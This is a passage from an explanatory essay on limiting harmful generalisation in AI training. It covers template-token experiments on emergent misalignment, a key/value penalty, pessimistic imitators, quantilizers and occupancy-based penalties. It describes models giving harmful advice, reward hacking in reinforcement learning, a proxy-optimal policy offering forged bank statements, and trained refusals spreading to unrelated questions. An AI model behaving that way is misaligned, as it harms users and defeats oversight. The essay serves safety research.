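One experiment trained models on bad financial advice and then replaced ten tokens in one part of the prompt with similar ones. Qwen2.5-7B's average alignment score was 39.7 on the original prompts. It rose to 73.2 when the text before the question changed and to 44.2 when the text after the question changed, but fell to 36.7 when the question itself changed. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. In one example, it told a bored user to invest in cryptocurrency, but suggested online games after small changes to the date and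 the markers before the question.

This shows that the text before the question matters, but odd changes to a prompt could affect a model in many ways. A second, more precise test left the prompt unchanged. For each token, a language model stores internal vectors, called keys and values, that later tokens use. The researchers replaced these vectors with the original model's, but only for the text before the question. The alignment score rose from 40.8 to 90.4 for Llama and from 39.7 to 86.5 for Qwen2.5. Replacing the vectors for the same number of tokens in the question had a smaller and less consistent effect.

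The part of the template that carries the misalignment varies between models. In Qwen3-8B, restoring the text before the question did not help, but restoring the text after it did. The researchers speculate that Alibaba trained this model with varied system prompts, so it relies less on any fixed opening. When they removed all the text before the question during training, misalignment still emerged in Llama and Qwen2.5, and the text after the question carried it instead, so deleting the template would not solve the problem.

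If this explanation is right, a KL penalty on training prompts cannot distinguish a model that gives bad advice because the question is about law from one that gives it because the template is present. Both models give the same answers to legal questions, so their KL divergence on the training prompts is identical. Only prompts on other subjects can distinguish them, although the small advantage of separate prompts in the researchers' own comparison suggests that a KL penalty makes limited use of this information.

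The remedy penalizes changes to the keys and values of the template tokens, relative to the size of the original vectors. The model reads from left to right, so the vectors for text before the question do not depend on the question, and the original values have to be computed only once. On bad legal advice, this penalty raised Llama's alignment score on general questions to 85.6, compared with 68.8 for the better KL penalty. It also weakened the narrow behavior more. On legal questions, where a lower score means that the model learned more of the intended bad advice, the score was 27.7, against 20.3 with that KL penalty and 13.3 with no safeguard.

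The penalty also limited the spread of harmless habits. A model trained to decline legal questions also declined 68% of unrelated questions, and the penalty reduced this to 20%. For a model trained to refuse financial questions, the rate fell from 91% to 47%. Another model, trained to answer factual questions with a single name or phrase, averaged 17 words on general requests without the penalty and 187 with it, and its factual answers stayed short.

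This explanation only partly fits the goblins. The Nerdy prompt was a system prompt, so the text before the question differed between the rewarded responses and the others. If the model had tied creature words to all of that text, they should have stayed mostly in responses to the Nerdy prompt. The role markers were presumably the same in both conditions, so the model could have tied the words to them instead, but OpenAI doesn't report a test of this kind.

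### What the evidence leaves open about reinforcement learning

Most of these results come from supervised fine-tuning. Its loss, −ln q, grows without limit as the example text becomes less likely under the model, so it pushes the model hard toward behavior that it would almost never produce. Reinforcement learning lacks this push because it learns only from sampled responses, and a bounded reward limits the gain from each one. KL weights therefore aren't comparable between the two settings. A weight of 0.1 in Kaczér and colleagues' loss opposes a much stronger push than it would in a reinforcement learning run with rewards between 0 and 1.

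These differences do not show which method spreads behavior more widely. Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed unrelated abilities less than supervised fine-tuning did, which would suggest less spread. But a reinforcement learning run can continue long after the model discovers an exploit, and, as described earlier, the usual KL weights often fail to stop reward hacking even on the training prompts. Zhao, Wu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues that reports emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production reinforcement learning, so the problem is not limited to supervised training.

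None of the experiments above measured whether a KL anchor prevents misalignment in large models trained by reinforcement learning. Kaczér and colleagues' only reinforcement learning test trained a 3-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. A KL weight of 0.1 lowered its final accuracy from 90.7% to 87.7%, but they didn't test for misalignment. Dierking and colleagues varied the KL weight, but they calculated the objective exactly for two possible answers, so their training used no sampling or long responses. OpenAI's models are far larger than the others and learned from real rewards, but it published neither the KL weight nor a comparison run.

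A direct test would train a model on a reward it can exploit, at several KL weights, applying the penalty to the training prompts in some runs and to separate prompts in others. It would also need many more test questions. Eight questions in three formats can reveal a model that misbehaves in one answer out of five, but would almost certainly miss a behavior that has risen from one answer in a million to one in 10,000. The test would also need long tasks in which the model uses tools, because the studies above tested only single answers to short questions.

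## Changing the reference or the measure of distance

Raising the penalty for a rare behavior on a given prompt requires a reference policy that gives the behavior less probability, or a measure of distance that rises faster than KL as the behavior becomes more common. Computing the KL divergence on more prompts, as some of the experiments above did, doesn't raise the penalty on any of them.

### An imitator that takes the lowest estimate

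The imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis about the trusted people gives it, so one plausible hypothesis is enough to rule an action out. A Bayesian imitator averages its hypotheses instead, so it gives an action some probability even if only one of them does.

To decide which hypotheses are plausible, the imitator ranks them by their weight given the record. It keeps a hypothesis if that hypothesis's weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designers choose. With weights of 0.9, 0.0995 and 0.0005 and α = 0.001, it keeps the first two and drops the third.

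Suppose that two equally weighted hypotheses remain, and the possible actions are A, B and X.

| Action | First hypothesis | Second hypothesis | Average (Bayesian imitator) | Lowest (pessimistic imitator) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.399 | 0.3495 | 0.3 |
| X | 0 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0 |
| Ask for help | | | | 0.1 |

The lowest probabilities add up to 0.9. With the remaining probability of 0.1, the imitator asks a trusted person to choose the action. A policy anchored to the Bayesian average could always choose X at a KL divergence of 7.6 nats, but a policy at any finite divergence from the pessimistic imitator never chooses X.

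In the earlier case of the clerk and the fire alarm, the hypotheses agree until an alarm sounds, so the pessimistic imitator has no reason to ask before then. If α is below 0.001, both hypotheses are still in the set when it sounds. The lowest probability for each payment is then zero, so the imitator asks. The clerk pays the supplier, which rules out the hypothesis that an alarm changes the clerk's behavior. The alarm let an optimizer switch behavior with little KL divergence, but it leads the pessimistic imitator to ask one question.

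The imitator updates its weights only on choices that the person made. Its own actions don't count as evidence about the person.

### Why the anchor becomes as strict as one to the people

Write ν for the pessimistic imitator, and suppose that the trusted policy τ is itself one of the plausible hypotheses at every step. The lowest probability in a set cannot exceed that of any member, so ν(a) ≤ τ(a) for every action a. The probability of a sequence is a product, so the inequality holds for whole sequences of actions too. For every sequence, then,

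ln(π/ν) ≥ ln(π/τ)

Averaging over the trained policy's own outputs gives KL(π ‖ ν) ≥ KL(π ‖ τ), so any policy within b nats of the imitator ν is also within b nats of the people's policy τ. Cohen and colleagues prove this guarantee, which an ordinary learned reference lacks, in the same paper as their negative results. Wrong hypotheses in the set can only lower ν, so they cause unnecessary questions but don't weaken the guarantee.

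The proof depends on τ staying in the set. With a prior weight of w, τ drops out only if the weighted average of all the hypotheses predicts the person's choices better than τ does by a factor of more than w/α. The chance that this ever happens is at most α/w, which is 1% when w is 1 in 1,000 and α is 1 in 100,000.

Nobody knows w in practice, so designers have to guess how small to make α. The set of hypotheses must also contain τ exactly. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call this infeasible in many real contexts, because any computational model of a person will differ somewhat from the person. They think an approximate match might be enough but do not prove it.

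Even when the guarantee holds, it is only as good as the behavior of the people used as the reference. A policy can still make their rare actions more common while staying within a KL budget, so the benefit is greatest for actions they never take.

The missing probability also uses up the KL budget. In the table above, a policy that always chose its own action would have a divergence of at least ln(1/0.9), or 0.105 nats, per decision, even if its choices were harmless. A hundred such decisions would use at least 10.5 nats. If the hypotheses disagreed completely, the divergence would be infinite for every action. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the trained policy decline to act, and recommend that a person choose the action whenever it declines. Giving unfinished histories a utility of zero encourages the policy to act whenever its budget allows.

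### How often the imitator asks

An imitator that always asked would match the people perfectly and be useless. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that requests become rarer. Let θ be the probability of asking at a given step, and let |A| be the number of possible actions. Then

expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ |A| · (24/w + 12) / α³

The right-hand side is finite, so θ cannot stay above any fixed level forever, though the imitator may still ask infinitely often. The bound implies that the expected number of requests in T steps grows no faster than T^(2/3). If the imitator runs a thousand times longer, the limit on its expected requests rises by a factor of 100, and the limit on their share of all steps falls by a factor of 10.

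A simulation illustrates the method with a travel agent who picks restaurant features for three fussy clients. The imitator has 531,441 hypotheses about the agent's habits, one of which is correct, and α is 10^−14. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked the agent for help about 487 times per run on average, and no client quit. Clients want a recommendation in only about three eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked in roughly 4% of the steps that required one.

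The proven limit is much weaker than this. If all the hypotheses start with equal weight, it is about 2 × 10^50 for the same simulation, whereas the observed sum of θ³ must have been below about 500. A related theorem limits the probability, when the imitator acts, of any event that would have been unlikely with the person in charge. With these settings and 1,000 steps, the theorem gives a useful limit only for events that would have had a probability below about e^(−6 × 10^18) with the person in charge. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge that the dependence on α and w is a weakness and don't know whether a better rate is possible.

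The rule is also hard to apply to a language model, because the model chooses thousands of tokens and people phrase the same thought in many ways. If the plausible hypotheses disagree enough to give a 2% chance of asking at each token, the chance of finishing a 500-token answer without asking is about 1 in 24,000. A usable version would probably have to compare hypotheses on whole answers or on their meaning. One forum reader also wondered what the imitator's questions would look like.

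### Approximating the pessimistic imitator

The exact method is intractable, and Cohen and colleagues ran no experiment with it. In 2024 they described how to approximate it as an open question and noted that nobody had trained a state-of-the-art language model this way. Ebtekar and Cohen's 2026 cautious agent relies on a Solomonoff-type prior, so it does not solve the tractability problem.

Developers could approximate this with an ensemble by training several models, taking the lowest probability any of them gives each token, and treating the missing probability as a request for help. Cohen and colleagues think this may be a step in the right direction, but they are reluctant to endorse it where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant hypotheses.

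The reluctance makes sense, because five models trained on the same text with the same architecture may share their mistakes. If their probabilities for some harmful action range from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 10,000, using the lowest instead of 1 in 10,000 raises the KL divergence of a policy that always chooses the action by 0.7 nats. The method needs at least one model that gives the action a probability close to zero. The robot policies described earlier became less uncertain away from the demonstrations, which suggests that networks can also be confidently wrong on inputs unlike their training data. Several such networks won't necessarily disagree.

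### Total variation distance

Cohen and colleagues also argue that other measures of distance are much worse than KL. Their evidence concerns total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of outcomes. A limit of 0.05 on this distance lets a policy move five percentage points of probability anywhere, including to outcomes that the reference never produces.

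They prove that under such a limit, the best policy raises the probability of an action above the reference's level only if that action has the highest expected proxy reward. Suppose the best policy had raised a lower-scoring action. Moving a small amount of probability from that action to the top-scoring one would increase the reward. It wouldn't increase the distance, because taking probability from the raised action reduces the distance and giving it to the top-scoring action adds at most as much. So the original policy wasn't the best.

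Suppose a loan applicant asks for help. The reference, here a perfect copy of the trusted people, gives honest advice 60% of the time, flattering advice 40% of the time, and never offers a forged bank statement. The proxy scores honesty at 0.2, flattery at 0.5 and forgery at 1. With a total variation limit of 0.05, the policy with the highest proxy score offers a forged statement 5% of the time and still flatters 40% of the time. With a KL penalty at β = 1 instead, flattery rises to 47% and forgery stays at zero.

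The proof covers only total variation, so it doesn't support the broader claim about other measures of distance. KL puts only a small penalty on making rare behaviors more likely, and some other measures penalize it more.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed one such alternative, the quantilizer. It ranks the reference's possible actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. Each action in that group becomes 1/q times as likely, and the rest get probability zero. With q = 0.1, no action becomes more than ten times as likely.

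This limits harm without anyone having to list the harms. Because π(y) ≤ ρ(y)/q for every output y, the average of any non-negative measure of harm is at most 1/q times its average under the reference. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports Taylor's result that quantilizers are optimal among strategies that meet this limit. According to *when to use quantilization*, the approach suits designers who may leave some failures out of the reward function, but not mistakes they often make themselves.

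A 0.1-quantilizer has a KL divergence of ln 10, or 2.3 nats, from the reference. If the reference shows some behavior once in 10,000 times, the quantilizer shows it at most once in 1,000, but another policy with the same KL divergence can show it about 32% of the time. Capping the growth of every output's probability at a factor of e^0.1 limits the same behavior to 1.1 in 10,000, while a KL budget of 0.1 nats allows it about 2.3% of the time. KL averages the log ratio over all outputs, so a policy can use the whole budget on one behavior.

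The cap also holds when rewards are heavy-tailed. In the earlier example, where the reference gets a reward above t with probability 1/t², the average reward is 2 for the reference and 6.3 for a 0.1-quantilizer. A KL budget of the same size sets no upper limit on the average.

Lowering q doesn't necessarily make the policy more useful. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of true utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, average utility among responses scoring above a threshold returns to the reference's level as the threshold rises. A quantilizer picks from the responses above a threshold, so under these conditions, pushing q toward zero would give up the limit on harm without making the policy more useful than the reference. With sufficiently light-tailed errors and unbounded utility, the same selection raises average utility without limit.

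For single responses, a similar cap needs no training. A system that samples ten responses from the reference policy and keeps the highest-scoring one makes no response more than ten times as likely as it was under that policy. Long tasks are harder because a cap of ten on each of six decisions still lets the whole sequence become a million times as likely. A cap on the whole sequence avoids this, but the system then has to sample and rank complete plans. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and in settings where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

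A critic on a forum argued that a quantilizer with a tiny q is in effect a perfect optimizer limited to strategies that take log₂(1/q) bits to specify, which is 30 bits when q is one in a billion. The objection resembles the argument about short programs in the theorem on unprecedented events. It applies less when q is 0.1, which allows only about three bits.

A quantilizer also multiplies the reference's mistakes. If the people being imitated never take some action but a learned reference takes it once in 10,000 times, a 0.1-quantilizer may take it once in 1,000. Only a better reference, such as the pessimistic imitator, would bring that rate to zero.

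### Comparing the situations that policies reach

In long tasks, a small change in each action can add up to a very different outcome. Suppose the reference steps left or right with equal probability, and the trained policy steps right 52% of the time. The KL divergence is 0.0008 nats per step. After 10,000 steps, the trained policy is on average 400 steps to the right of its starting point, and the reference ends at least that far to the right only about 3 times in 100,000.

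*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore compares policies by their occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is the distribution of situations it reaches and actions it takes in them, with later steps counting for less. In one simulation, a policy dosed insulin for diabetes patients, and the proxy reward put too much weight on the price of insulin. The trained policy was only slightly more likely than the reference to give a little less insulin, but typical glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range.

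They also replace KL with the chi-squared divergence, which averages the probability ratio minus one, whereas KL averages the ratio's logarithm. If the reference policy shows a behavior 1 time in 10,000, a policy that always shows it has a chi-squared divergence of 9,999 and a KL of 9.2. A policy that shows it 1% of the time has a chi-squared divergence of 0.98 and a KL of 0.036.

Their main theorem defines a good proxy as one that correlates with the true reward on the reference's own behavior. Call the correlation r, and measure gains in standard deviations under the reference. Then

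gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

The proxy is r times the true reward plus a part that is uncorrelated with it. A chi-squared divergence of χ² can move the average of any quantity by at most √χ² standard deviations. This limits how much of a proxy gain can come from the uncorrelated part, and the true reward must account for the rest. With r = 0.9 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of 1 standard deviation guarantees a true gain of at least 0.63 standard deviations, while a proxy gain of 0.4 doesn't guarantee any true gain. Developers would have to estimate r, since they usually can't observe the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can give a comparable guarantee.

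They tested the penalties in four simulations where they knew the true reward. The table gives median scores over five runs, in thousands for traffic and insulin. Higher is better. In the gridworld, the proxy rewards a robot for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered.

| Simulation | Reference | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on occupancy | Chi-squared on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
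| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

For insulin dosing, the penalty on actions prevented disaster but gave no improvement over the reference, while the occupancy penalties cut the loss by about a third. These results are for the penalty weight that worked best, and a developer who can't see the true reward can't choose the weight that way. However, Laidlaw and colleagues report that occupancy and chi-squared penalties tended to work over a wider range of weights.

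For a chatbot that gives one reply, the whole reply is a single action, so penalties on actions and on occupancy are equivalent. In this setting, chi-squared scored 16.94, KL 16.81 and the reference 16.37. The KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27, so chi-squared's advantage over KL is slight. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the choice between action and occupancy penalties to matter more for language models that hold long conversations or use tools.

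Occupancy measures are harder to compute than token probabilities, which a developer can read directly from both models. Laidlaw and colleagues had to train another network to distinguish the situations one policy reaches from those the other reaches, then infer the ratio of their occupancy measures from its output. That network has little data to learn from in situations the reference almost never reaches, and those matter most here.

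An occupancy penalty also doesn't make KL stricter than a limit on KL over the whole task. Comparing situations discards some of the information in the full sequence of actions, and discarding information can't increase KL. In the drifting walker example, the total KL over 10,000 steps is 8 nats, and the KL between the final positions is about the same. The advantage of using occupancy is that a policy can act differently with little penalty as long as it ends up in similar situations.

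The same fact limits a forum reader's suggestion to apply a KL penalty to summaries of a text as well as to its tokens. A KL budget on the full text already limits the KL on any summary, so the extra penalty would help only if its reference came from somewhere else, such as counts of what people do.

Kwa and colleagues object that KL has the same weakness when applied to the states a policy visits. Their construction needs only a heavy-tailed reward, and a policy can make extremely rewarding states slightly more common, just as it can with responses. The objection applies to the KL versions of Laidlaw and colleagues' method, but much less to the chi-squared versions. In both earlier examples where a policy gained 200 points of reward with almost no KL divergence, the chi-squared divergence is about 10,000.

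Chi-squared also has a limit, because the theorem assumes that rewards have finite variance under the reference. Suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t^1.5, which gives a finite average but an infinite variance. A policy can raise its average reward by about 300 at a chi-squared divergence of 0.01 by very slightly increasing the chance of a reward above a trillion.

### The cost of staying with familiar behavior

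Critics of Cohen and colleagues' proposal say that it works only for tasks that people can do. They argue that designers who want superhuman results need a more direct account of which outcomes are good, and that an anchor to human behavior only hinders them.

Simple arithmetic supports the complaint. Suppose a chess program plays 40 moves, each of which a good human player would choose 10% of the time. No single move looks strange, but a policy that always plays that sequence has a KL divergence of 92 nats from the human player. A 20-nat budget for the game would rule it out, although the silent teacher needed at most 20 nats.

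Cohen and colleagues accept a limit of this kind. They write that their paper offers a path to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance" but not to the best possible performance. With a KL budget of ten nats, a policy can still give, every time, an answer as good as a person's best in about 22,000 attempts, if the reward can identify it.

Cohen and Hutter took up the same question for an agent that plans pessimistically instead of imitating. They argue informally that if a pattern in the world justifies a generalization with more confidence than the agent's pessimism requires, the agent should exploit the pattern, even if its human mentor doesn't. They expect such an agent to outperform its mentor but have not proved it. Asymptotic optimality, the stronger formal standard for agents in general environments, requires an agent to eventually do as well as possible, but they showed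 elsewhere that it precludes safe behavior.

A reward can score behavior that a record of past behavior doesn't include, but this helps only if those scores are accurate, and developers use anchors because they doubt that they are. It is easy to check whether a program won at chess, but much harder to check whether a plan to eliminate malaria has acceptable side effects. A high score for an unfamiliar plan may be the kind of error that an anchor is meant to contain.

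Asking for help doesn't solve the problem, because a pessimistic imitator asks most often in situations where it has few demonstrations, and the person who answers may not know what to do either. Someone also has to be available to answer. A coding agent running overnight would have to stop at its first serious doubt and wait until morning.
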